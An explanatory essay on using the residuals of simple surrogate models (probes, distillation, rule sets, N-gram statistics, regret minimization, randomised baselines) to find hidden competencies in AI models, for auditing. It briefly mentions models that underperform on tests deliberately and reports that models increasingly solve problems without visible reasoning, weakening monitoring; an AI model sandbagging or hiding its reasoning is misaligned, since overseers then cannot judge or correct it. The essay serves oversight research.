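# Using the residuals of simple explanatory models to locate hidden competencies in AI models

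## What is a residual, and why look for hidden competencies in it?

A residual is the part of a quantity that a model of it fails to predict. If a regression line predicts that a house will sell for $300,000 and it sells for $340,000, the residual is $40,000. Nobody can tell what a large language model is able to do by reading its billions of parameters, so researchers fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to predict some of its behaviour or internal states. The residual is then whatever the surrogate fails to predict about them.

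Some of the surrogate's errors may be worth examining, because even a good simple account of a model could leave out a hidden competence. A hidden competence is an ability the model has but does not show in its ordinary behaviour or on standard tests.

### Residuals in statistics

Statisticians have long used residuals as clues to what a model is missing. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes how this works in exploratory data analysis. An analyst proposes a model, looks at the inputs where its predictions differ from the data, guesses at a feature those inputs share, adds that feature to the model, refits it and repeats the process. For example, if the houses with large positive residuals in a model of house prices are all on a lakefront, the analyst has learned that the model lacks a variable for lakefront location.

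The routine has a known weakness, which is noise. Let f(x) be the true function, g(x) the analyst's model, and y the data, equal to f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². Then the expected squared residual is

E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ²

Only the first term on the right has anything to do with what the model is missing. Worse, an analyst who works through the largest residuals in a big dataset will mostly be looking at noise, because the most extreme accident grows more extreme as the data pile up. (Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, scientific regret minimization, compares the simple model with a powerful predictive model instead of with the raw data.)

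Part of this difficulty goes away when the subject is an AI model, because an auditor can give it the same input a hundred times and average out the randomness in its answers, pushing σ² close to zero. The remaining residual is a real gap between the surrogate and the model, though not necessarily an interesting one.

### The definition

Write M for the large model, S for the surrogate and x for an input. The residual at x is

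r(x) = D(M(x), S(x))

where D is some measure of disagreement. D can be as crude as 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, or it can be a difference between two probabilities or a distance between two vectors. M(x) can be the model's output, or it can be its internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an output. (A transformer, the usual design for a language model, also has a "residual stream" running through its layers. The name is a coincidence.) Anyone who can query a model can compute a residual on outputs, while a residual on activations requires access to the model's insides. The extra access may be worth having: Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that input-output behaviour alone may not reveal every dangerous behaviour, and one of their examples is a model that underperforms on tests deliberately.

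A surrogate in this sense is built to reproduce a model's outputs, whether or not they are correct. *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (Li, Grant and Griffiths, 2022), for example, fits surrogates to families of small neural networks using the networks' own predictions rather than the true answers. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the model, which is separate from its accuracy. If a language model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a surrogate with perfect fidelity also gives Sydney, and the residual on that question is zero.

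The size of a residual also depends on choices the researcher makes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate and asks researchers to declare three things: which queries about the network the surrogate should answer, which class of surrogates they allowed, and how they measure discrepancy. Changing any of these changes r, even though M stays the same.

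A test on medical models suggests how much the choice of surrogate can matter. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model and an analyst each produced surrogates for the same 32 models of patient risk. The study measured the gap between the surrogates' predictions and the models' in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a predicted probability p. The average gap was 0.126 for the language model's surrogates and 0.186 for the analyst's, or about 3 and 5 percentage points for a patient whose risk is near 50%. The analyst's residual was therefore about 1.5 times as large, but the language model's surrogates were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Someone who saw only the analyst's results could easily have attributed the extra residual to hidden structure, when a longer formula would have captured it.

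### An example with sums

Suppose a tester tries a language model on addition and arrives at a simple surrogate: the model adds correctly when both numbers have at most three digits, and gets everything longer wrong. Let M(x) record whether the model's answer is right, let S(x) be the surrogate's prediction of that, and let D be 0 when they match and 1 when they do not. Five invented sums might come out like this:

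| Sum | Model's answer | Result | Surrogate's prediction | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 85 | 132 | right | right | 0 |
| 512 + 388 | 900 | right | right | 0 |
| 4,821 + 3,694 | 8,515 | right | wrong | 1 |
| 70,256 + 18,967 | 89,223 | right | wrong | 1 |
| 638,417 + 252,806 | 891,213 | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The residual is the set of longer sums that the model gets right. The last row contributes nothing to it because the model fails there, as the surrogate predicted.

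The hypothesis examined here, generalised from cases like this one, is that residuals concentrate where unexplained cognition is. It must be testable to be useful to an auditor, and one fair reading is comparative. An auditor who investigates the inputs with the largest r should find abilities or goals that the existing account misses more often than in the same number of inputs picked at random. The comparison is needed because a random sample will sometimes contain such an ability too.

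Looking for hidden competencies is somewhat urgent because auditors are losing another source of evidence, the reasoning that models write down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took one of the institute's tests and solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For the models tested before it, the figure was about 6 minutes.

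### Five ways to obtain a residual

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts some property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations on many inputs, label each input for the property (for example, as a true or false statement), and train the probe to predict the labels. If it succeeds, its weights give a direction in activation space that correlates with the property. A probe is an unusual surrogate because it is trained on labels rather than on the model's answers. Its residual is the set of inputs on which its predictions disagree with the model's behaviour, as when the model affirms a statement that the probe classifies as false. The labels that the probe cannot recover form a second kind of residual, where the model may represent the property in a form that no linear probe can find.

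In distillation, engineers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible answers, which carries more information than the top answer alone. A common measure of the residual is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_T log(p_T / p_S), where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each possible answer. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A coarser measure is the list of tasks that the teacher passes and the student fails. The student is simpler than the teacher in that it is smaller, but it is generally also a neural network, so it is not much easier to interpret.

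**Rule-based surrogates** are decision trees, lists of if-then rules, or formulas with named terms, which a person can check line by line. The clinical surrogates above were formulas of this kind, and some of their terms were products of two others. The residual is the set of cases where the rules and the model give different verdicts, or the numerical gap between them where both give a number. Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that the valuable abilities of a language model must lie in this residual.

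A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder uses those strengths to add up directions from a learned dictionary, producing a reconstruction *â*. The dictionary is large because many researchers think networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. The residual is the vector *a* − *â*, and the simplest *D* is its length. Researchers can also replace *a* with *â* while the model runs and measure how much worse the model performs, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. The two measures can disagree, because a small error in a direction that strongly affects the model's output can reduce performance more than a large error in another direction.

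**Model diffing** compares related versions of a model, usually from before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). The earlier version serves as S. Auditors may know it better than M, though it is no simpler, and the difference between the two is what the further training changed. *Activation Oracles* (2025) takes the difference between the two versions' activations on the same prompt and passes it to a language model trained to describe activations in words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the describing model identified the subject of the fine-tuning even though the prompt was innocuous.

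### What a residual may contain

A residual may contain the effects of competence, but also those of memorised exceptions, idiosyncratic errors, and the surrogate's own failures. The r values alone don't distinguish these sources.

If the model gets 940 of 1,000 freshly drawn four-digit sums right, it has some procedure for adding four-digit numbers, a competence that the tester underestimated. If it gets only 12 right, and they are sums like 2,000 + 2,000 that people often write down, it more likely memorised them, though each of those 12 still has r = 1. A residual can also come from an idiosyncratic error. Suppose the model answers 606 + 707 with 1,331 but gets 605 + 707 and 606 + 708 right. The surrogate predicted success, so r is again 1, but the model has no extra ability here, and the tester can't infer anything about neighbouring cases from the mistake.

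The surrogate's own failures are the largest worry, because they can appear anywhere and in any quantity. They have three sources.

A surrogate has too little capacity when no surrogate of its form could have matched the model. Li and colleagues encountered this with networks whose output rises to a sharp point and then falls. Their surrogate reproduced the rise and fall but not the sharp point, because its mathematical form produces smooth curves. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that a simple surrogate may misrepresent a strongly nonlinear model. The clinical audit partly fits this pattern. The language model's surrogates did worst on neural networks, with an average gap of 0.269, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe.

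With too little training, the fitting procedure misses a better surrogate of the same form. Li and colleagues guarded against this by fitting from three random starting points and keeping the best result. A surrogate fitted to too little data learns chance patterns in its sample. For example, a tester who fits a decision tree to 50 sums may get a rule that the model fails whenever the second number ends in 7, and will then find a residual on every such sum the model gets right.

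Every residual is in a sense a failure of the surrogate, including the one in the table, where the rule stopped at three digits and the model went further. The useful distinction is whether correcting the surrogate adds to the list of things the model can do. Correcting the rule about three digits adds to that list, but correcting the rule about sevens leaves it unchanged.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations may match a network equally well on the inputs researchers have examined but diverge on others. More fitting does not remove this problem. Two auditors with equally faithful surrogates could therefore find their residuals in different places once they move out of distribution, to inputs unlike those they used for fitting. Hidden abilities are quite likely to appear on such inputs, since people have already tested the familiar ones.

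### Two directions of mismatch

In the addition example, the model does more than the surrogate predicts. Its outputs already show the ability, and the auditor knows the correct answers. Testing the model on new inputs can then show how far the ability extends and whether it is more than memorization.

A probe can also produce the opposite mismatch, reading more from a model's activations than the model expresses. For example, a model might answer a chemistry question wrongly while a probe recovers the right answer from its activations. This is much weaker evidence of a hidden competency than the addition case, because nobody has seen the model use the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how weak such evidence can be. The experiment replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A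 simple probe on the resulting activations could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones at a nontrivial rate, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about film reviews. The likely explanation is that traces of the words survive in the activations and the probe itself learns which traces go with favourable sentences.

Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses. To test a hypothesis, a researcher has to alter the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answer changes.

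## How can an auditor separate signal from error in a residual?

Agrawal and colleagues designed scientific regret minimization to separate signal from noise in residuals in psychology, where the noise is much worse than in AI. Two people who face the same dilemma often choose differently, and a psychologist usually can't put it to either of them a hundred times. The method counts an error as "regret" only if a better model could have predicted the case, so it excludes errors that come from noise.

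### Scientific regret minimization

The method needs a large dataset and two models of it. The simple model, g(x), is one that a person can interpret. The predictor, f̂(x), is a flexible machine-learning model such as a neural network, and nobody has to understand how it works. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit both models to the same data.
2. Subtract g(x) from f̂(x) for every input and rank the inputs by the size of the difference.
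3. Look for something that the inputs at the top of the ranking have in common.
4. Add it to the simple model as a new term, refit, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the simple model predicts about as well as the predictor, then test the new terms in fresh experiments.

Agrawal and colleagues call y − g(x), the gap between the data and the simple model, the raw residual. They call f̂(x) − g(x) the smoothed residual. What the analyst really wants is the true residual, f(x) − g(x), but nobody can observe f. The raw residual differs from it by the noise in the data, and the smoothed residual differs from it by the predictor's own error. Their condition for preferring the smoothed residual is

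E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²] < σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second term on the left is the predictor's squared error. The first term measures whether the predictor's errors line up with the gap that the analyst is looking for. If they are unrelated to it and average out to zero, the first term vanishes, and the predictor's mean squared error only has to be smaller than the noise variance. More data usually improves the predictor but does nothing to σ², so a large enough dataset should satisfy the condition.

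Some numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the true gap has a variance of 0.04, which means that the simple model is typically off by about 0.2. Suppose also that the data are single yes-or-no choices. A choice that people make 70% of the time has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If this noise is independent of the gap, the correlation between the raw residual and the true gap is

√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.21)) = √0.16 = 0.4

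With a predictor whose error is independent of the gap and has a variance of 0.01, the correlation between the smoothed residual and the true gap is

√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01)) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89

Squaring these figures shows that 16% of the raw residual's variance is real, compared with 80% of the smoothed residual's. The predictor cuts the noise variance from 0.21 to 0.01, as much as averaging 21 independent answers to each question would.

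Agrawal and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data, where they knew the true function. They fitted a linear model and a neural network to noisy points drawn from a polynomial. Once the network's error fell below the noise, the smoothed residuals tracked the true ones better than the raw residuals did. Nobody can check this directly with real data, so their rule of thumb was to trust the network once it predicted better than the simple model.

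The condition can mislead if the errors are not independent. Suppose the predictor makes exactly the same mistakes as the simple model, so that f̂ = g. In the example above, the left side of the inequality is then −0.08 + 0.04 = −0.04, which is less than 0.21, so the condition holds. But the smoothed residual is zero for every input and contains no information. A good predictor therefore needs to make different mistakes from the simple model as well as have a low error.

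### The Moral Machine study

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians.

The simple model gave a value to each of 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and added up the values on each side. It then applied a penalty to a side if saving it meant swerving, and another if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. The more one side's total exceeded the other's, the more likely the model predicted people were to save that side. The model had 22 parameters, while the neural network used as a predictor had more than 3,000.

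The largest raw residual came from a dilemma with four people on one side and a dog and three cats on the other. According to the data, 99.4% of the 649 participants chose to kill the people. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues then looked at 44 very similar dilemmas, where between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people. The simple model was about right, and an analyst who started with the largest raw residual would have been trying to explain an error in the data.

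Agrawal and colleagues describe this fault as noise, but it is too large to be ordinary sampling noise, because with 649 participants and a true rate near 17%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. A recording error seems much more likely. AI auditors can encounter the same problem. If an answer key is wrong, the same false residual will appear every time the auditor repeats the question. Checking neighbouring inputs, as Agrawal and colleagues did, can catch this kind of error.

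The largest smoothed residuals came from dilemmas in which the car could stay in its lane and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. In one of these dilemmas, about 30% of 2,541 participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%, but the simple model predicted 70%, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people apply a separate rule of saving humans over animals whatever the traffic situation. Another cluster of large residuals suggested that people prefer to save the young over the old. The researchers added these two contrasts and four others (such as male versus female) to the model, and repeated the process three times.

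| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial simple model | 0.756 |
| After round 1 (six contrasts between groups) | 0.760 |
| After round 2 (further contrasts, such as pregnant women versus others) | 0.764 |
| After round 3 (two-way combinations) | 0.764 |
| After round 4 (three-way combinations) | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Upper bound | 0.804 |

The upper bound comes from the majority answer to each dilemma in the same data, so it is probably a little too high. The final model matched the network's accuracy, and a person can still read every term in it.

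The total improvement was only 1.2 percentage points, but it led to three specific claims about moral judgement. Agrawal and colleagues preregistered their predictions and tested these claims in experiments with 2,086 new participants.

- **Criminals.** The rule about saving humans over animals worked badly when the human was a criminal. In the experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
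- **Children who cross illegally.** Participants were lenient with children who crossed illegally on their own, but less so when an adult was with them. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons in which they predicted no difference came out that way.
- **Crossings without a signal.** When there was no signal, participants treated people whom they generally valued less (men compared with women, or large people compared with athletes) almost as if they were crossing illegally, provided the car was already heading towards them. All four predicted differences appeared, as did all four predicted non-differences.

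Altogether, 36 of 38 predictions held. Twelve of the 38 were predictions of no difference, which are easier to get right, but the result is still good evidence that a residual can lead to real and quite subtle regularities. It is weaker evidence for smoothing, because Agrawal and colleagues didn't run matching experiments on ideas drawn from the raw residuals.

### Automating the search

Step 3, finding what the badly predicted inputs have in common, took human judgement. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call the usual approach the "method of staring" and use a language model instead. Their predictor was Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, so they did not have to collect a huge new dataset.

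One test of the system used a task in which people chose between two fictitious products after seeing which ones four experts approved of. The experts' reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. For each choice a participant made, the system compared the log-likelihoods that Centaur and a simple cognitive model assigned to it. Where Centaur's was higher by at least 0.05, the system passed the case and the simple model's code to the language model Qwen3-32B, which then wrote a new version of the code.

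After five rounds, the rewritten models had an average Akaike information criterion of 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 71.7 for the best rewritten model. The criterion falls as fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Many of the models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert without ignoring the other three. The result is promising, but the task is small and psychologists already understood it fairly well.

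The selection rule differs slightly from the smoothed residual because it depends on what each participant happened to choose. If Centaur gives an option 75% and the simple model gives it 70%, the program flags the case only if the participant picks that option. This reintroduces some noise, but it also offers some protection against Centaur's errors, since Centaur must have predicted the actual choice better than the simple model did.

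That protection may be useful because a smoothed residual inherits the predictor's errors. Several cognitive scientists doubt that Centaur works the way people do, according to a news story in Science (2025). Critics pointed out that it could recall far more digits than people can and produced superhuman reaction times. An analyst who trusts Centaur too much could end up explaining its quirks instead of human behaviour.

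Testing on fresh data is the best way to separate signal from error in a residual. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AutoCog, a system in which language-model agents turn competing theories into programs, design experiments to tell them apart and collect data from participants online. The agents then work out why the theories failed and write a better one. In tests on simulated behaviour, AutoCog recovered the decision strategies behind the data, including some unconventional ones, which suggests that it does more than repeat ideas already built into its language models. An AI auditor could run a similar loop much more cheaply, because a new experiment on a model requires only another batch of prompts.

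### When the object of study is a network

Now let the network M take the place of the people. If an auditor can read M's output probabilities directly, there is no measurement noise, and σ² is zero. No predictor can improve on that, because M(x) − S(x) already is the true residual. (An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a whole type of network also has to allow for variation between training runs, as researchers do when they compare networks with N-gram rules.)

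The remaining question is whether the residual contains true information about the world. Imagine a surrogate that gives each of 1,000 statements a 60% chance of being true. The large model gives 90% to half of them and 30% to the other half, so the residual is +0.3 or −0.3 everywhere. Here are two ways the facts might turn out:

| | True statements among the 500 rated 90% | True statements among the 500 rated 30% |
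|---|---|---|
| The model knows something | 450 | 150 |
| The model knows nothing extra | 300 | 300 |

The residuals are identical in both rows, but in the top row they reflect a competence that the surrogate lacks, and in the bottom row they are all error. The auditor can't tell which row applies without the true answers, so the dataset must include them along with the inputs and the model's outputs.

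### Comparing errors against real outcomes

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used data of this kind to audit commercial and police risk scores. They couldn't query the scoring models, but for each one they had a file of cases that gave the score, the later outcome, and some facts about the case.

They trained two transparent models on each file. The mimic learned to predict the score, and the outcome model learned to predict what really happened. Both were iGAMs, which add up a separate curve for each input and can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Because the two models have the same form, an auditor can compare them curve by curve.

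Tan and colleagues first tried the method on cases where they had some idea of the answer. A published formula for judging whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon gives three facts the weights 3, 1 and 1. The mimic recovered these weights exactly and gave zero to everything else. The Chicago police had published 16 facts about each person and said their model used only eight. The mimic gave weight to only those eight.

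Tan and colleagues then examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The mimic treated defendants aged 18 and 19 as low risk, while in the outcome model their risk was about the highest of any age. This looks like an error in COMPAS rather than special insight, though the researchers are cautious about the cause. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, and COMPAS may also handle combinations of factors badly.

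Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing inputs, which measures the correlation between the sizes of the mimic's errors and the outcome model's errors. Suppose a scoring model uses a rare but important fact, such as a past escape from custody, that is missing from the auditor's file. The mimic will give the few people it applies to a score that is much too low. The outcome model will underestimate their risk for the same reason, so the two models will make their large errors on the same people.

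For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three datasets, the correlation was close to zero, with no upper limit above 0.03. A correlation of 0.12 is small, but a large one was hardly possible with a noisy yes-or-no outcome.

The test does have an alternative explanation. Two models of the same class also share the same limitations, so if the score and the outcome both depend on some complicated pattern that iGAM can't express, both models will go wrong in the same places. Tan and colleagues' other results help to rule this out. They trained several classes of student to reproduce each score, including random forests, which combine many decision trees and can capture much more complicated patterns than a linear model. These were the typical errors (root mean squares):

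| Scoring model | Scale | Linear student | iGAM with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

Replacing a linear student with a random forest cut the error by 24% for the loan scores and 20% for the Chicago scores, so some of the linear students' residual came from patterns too complicated for them to capture. For COMPAS, the error fell by only 4%, and no student's error was much below 2. That is large on a ten-point scale. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, giving everyone 5.5 would produce an error of about 2.9.

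A shortage of data doesn't explain the mimic's error either. When Tan and colleagues added 3,000 people to the training data, the error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. When they cut the data to 1,000 people, it rose only to 2.1. They concluded that missing inputs were a bigger problem than too little data.

It is less clear what the missing inputs were. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* says COMPAS uses up to 137 variables from a questionnaire. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs. ProPublica, the news organisation that obtained the data, reported that the company had told it the formula includes education levels and whether a defendant has a job. All of these are ordinary facts about a person. Mistakes in filling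 in the questionnaire could also have made some scores impossible to reproduce, but random mistakes would be unrelated to who reoffends, so they wouldn't explain the correlation.

The COMPAS residual was therefore large, persistent and partly related to real outcomes, yet it pointed to missing columns in a file rather than complex reasoning. The same could easily happen with a language model, which may have received a system prompt, a retrieved document or an earlier part of the conversation that the auditor's surrogate did not. An auditor should check that the surrogate and the model have the same inputs before attributing a residual to a hidden competence.

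A correlation near zero is less informative than a positive one because the test only detects missing inputs that help to predict the outcome. If a scoring model relied on something irrelevant to the outcome, such as the day of the week, leaving it out would cause errors in the mimic but not in the outcome model.

### Residual risk

When Tan and colleagues compared several classes of student, they were informally estimating what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls residual risk. In the notation used for residuals earlier, the risk of a surrogate S is its average residual over the inputs of interest:

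L(S) = E[D(M(x), S(x))]

The residual risk of a class of surrogates is the lowest value of L(S) that any member of the class can reach. Better fitting or more data cannot reduce a surrogate's error below that level.

Nobody can observe the residual risk directly, so it has to be estimated from the best surrogate found so far. This estimate is usually too high. COMPAS is a fairly clear case, because more data barely helped and three quite different model classes all stopped improving at about 2.

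A high residual risk shows that the class is inadequate for these inputs, but not why. A low one doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because any class broad enough to include the large model itself has a residual risk of zero and explains nothing. It makes sense to report residual risk for several classes, from simple to complicated, and see where it drops.

Residual risk is also an average, so it is a poor guide to rare behaviour. If an unexpected ability appears on one input in 10,000, and D is 0 or 1, the ability adds at most 0.0001 to the average. An auditor looking for such an ability has to examine individual residuals.

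### Comparison with randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "active" regions in the salmon's brain because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. For AI, the paper proposes also running every analysis on a network that can't have the ability in question, to measure how much the method finds when the ability is absent. The simplest choice is a copy of the model with random weights, as in the BERT experiment described earlier. Researchers use control tasks with probes for the same purpose.

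The test works as follows. The researcher computes some statistic for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and then computes it again for B randomised networks. If k of the randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. An auditor who runs many tests needs more randomised networks. For example, testing all 12 layers of the standard BERT model at an overall level of 0.05, with the simplest correction for multiple tests, requires p-values below about 0.0042 and therefore at least 239 randomised networks.

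The paper applies the test, with 100 randomised networks each time, to three kinds of probe:

- **Favourable and unfavourable film reviews.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing. None of them did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT beat the randomised networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
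- **The location of places.** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the randomised networks kept the trained model's word embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before any further processing. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. After passing through randomised layers this fell to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network was clearly ahead.

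The comparison with randomised networks measures what the trained network adds to the information that survives random processing. Much of the information about parts of speech is in the words themselves and does survive, so a trained network can contain this information and still fail to beat the randomised ones.

The choice of baseline matters a lot. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts inside networks that solve differential equations, and it compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. A finding counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these baselines. The paper also considers a check that takes less computation, shuffling a concept's values across the points where the researchers measure it. This check turned out to be useless because shuffling destroys the smoothness of the data, so every smooth concept passes easily.

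To test a residual, an auditor can repeat the analysis on randomised networks, fitting the same class of surrogate, collecting the inputs with the largest residuals, and searching them for patterns in the same way. If the search finds "hidden abilities" about as often in the randomised networks as in the real model, they come from the surrogate or from the search itself.

Comparison with a randomised network is a weak test. Such a network has no abilities, but it has no memorised exceptions or learned mistakes either, so a residual full of those would pass. A network trained on different material, like the second baseline in *PhysSAE*, is a stricter comparison. For a suspected ability in chemistry, the auditor could use a language model of the same design whose training data contained no chemistry. If the same residual appears there, knowledge of chemistry can't be the explanation. If it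 doesn't, the auditor still has to test the audited model on new chemistry problems to see whether it learned a method or only memorised answers.

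## What do rules and simplified copies of a model miss?

A language model learns many regularities that a person could write down as rules. For example, the next word after "once upon a" is nearly always "time". A set of such rules can serve as a surrogate that takes little compute to run. Researchers can also simplify a copy of the model by removing detail from its internal calculations, then see where its predictions differ from the original's.

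### N-gram rules

An N-gram is a run of N consecutive tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules from the N-grams in a model's training data. Each rule takes the last few tokens of the context and either keeps, drops or marginalises each one. Marginalising a token means allowing any other token in its place. The rule then gives each possible next token t the probability

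R(t) = (times t follows the pattern) / (times any token follows the pattern)

Suppose the context is "the tired dog". A rule that keeps all three words counts what followed "the tired dog" in the training data. A rule that drops "tired" counts what followed "the dog". A rule that marginalises "tired" counts what followed "the", then any one word, then "dog", so it also includes what followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are several hundred rules.

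Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. At each of about 22,000 tokens from 100 new stories, Nguyen compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of every rule and picked the closest rule. That rule's top choice matched the model's 79% of the time. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

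These figures do not mean that the rules can predict the model 79% or 68% of the time, because Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction. Nguyen accordingly calls the rules descriptive rather than explanatory. A proper surrogate has to work from the input alone. One fixed rule in the study does this: it uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training data. It does much worse, as this comparison shows (with a slightly different measure of closeness, which lowers the top figures a little):

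| Patterns allowed | How the rule is chosen | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken runs of recent tokens | Longest run found in the training data | 57% | 44% |
| Unbroken runs of recent tokens | Closest to the model's prediction | 66% | 53% |
| Runs with some tokens dropped | Closest to the model's prediction | 71% | 58% |
| Runs with some tokens dropped or marginalised | Closest to the model's prediction | 78% | 65% |

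Hindsight alone adds 9 percentage points, and it can add more when the list of rules is longer. Nguyen points out that a list with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty, would match the model's top choice every time. Nguyen therefore also measured the distance between the rule's whole distribution and the model's, ½ Σ |p − q|. On TinyStories, the average distance to the closest rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so rules with more context did fit better. But a distance of 0.27 still means that the rule and the model place more than a quarter of their probability on different tokens.

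Some of the residual is probably due to the rules having less context than the model. The rules use at most seven tokens, while the model can use everything back to the start of the story. If the model gets a character's name right because the name appeared 50 words earlier, this leaves a residual even though the model did nothing very complicated. This is the same problem as the missing inputs in the COMPAS audit.

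Much of the rest seems to be specific to individual training runs. Nguyen trained the model five times, changing only the order of the data, and compared the runs' predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. Where the runs agreed, some rule usually fitted their predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training data. The poor fits were mostly in contexts where the runs disagreed. This is partly inevitable, since Nguyen was looking for one rule to fit all five runs, and no rule can match five different predictions. But the runs could have agreed on many predictions that no rule fitted, and they seldom did. For small models and short contexts, this is evidence against assuming that the N-gram residual reflects hidden abilities. An auditor with several training runs could set aside the residuals that differ between them, but might then discard an ability that only one run learned.

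The effect of model size is harder to interpret. On Wikipedia, the largest of three models predicted the next token correctly 54.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the smallest. Agreement with the closest rule also rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.0%, though it should have fallen if the extra ability lay outside the rules. Hindsight may explain this too. A larger model could improve by following a better rule more often, which would leave no residual because the method doesn't predict which rule the model will follow.

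With fixed N-grams, a difference between large and small models does appear. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found that larger models moved further from the shortest N-grams as training went on. It also reports that word frequency, N-gram probability and similarity of meaning together explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models give to words. That figure is the maximum across more than 1,400 models and training checkpoints, so it is a poor guide to the residual of any particular model.

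### Simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs

The best evidence that a residual can contain real competence comes from *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict which closing bracket comes next, a model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

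Transformers find earlier tokens through attention. Each earlier token has a vector called a key, the current token has one called a query, and the better the two match, the more the earlier token affects the calculation. In the bracket models, the first layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth. The second layer then used this depth to find the unclosed bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries of the second layer in two ways and left everything else unchanged. The first, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and they kept only the top few of 32 directions. The second, clustering, replaces each vector with the average of a group of similar ones. They fitted both to 1,000 training strings.

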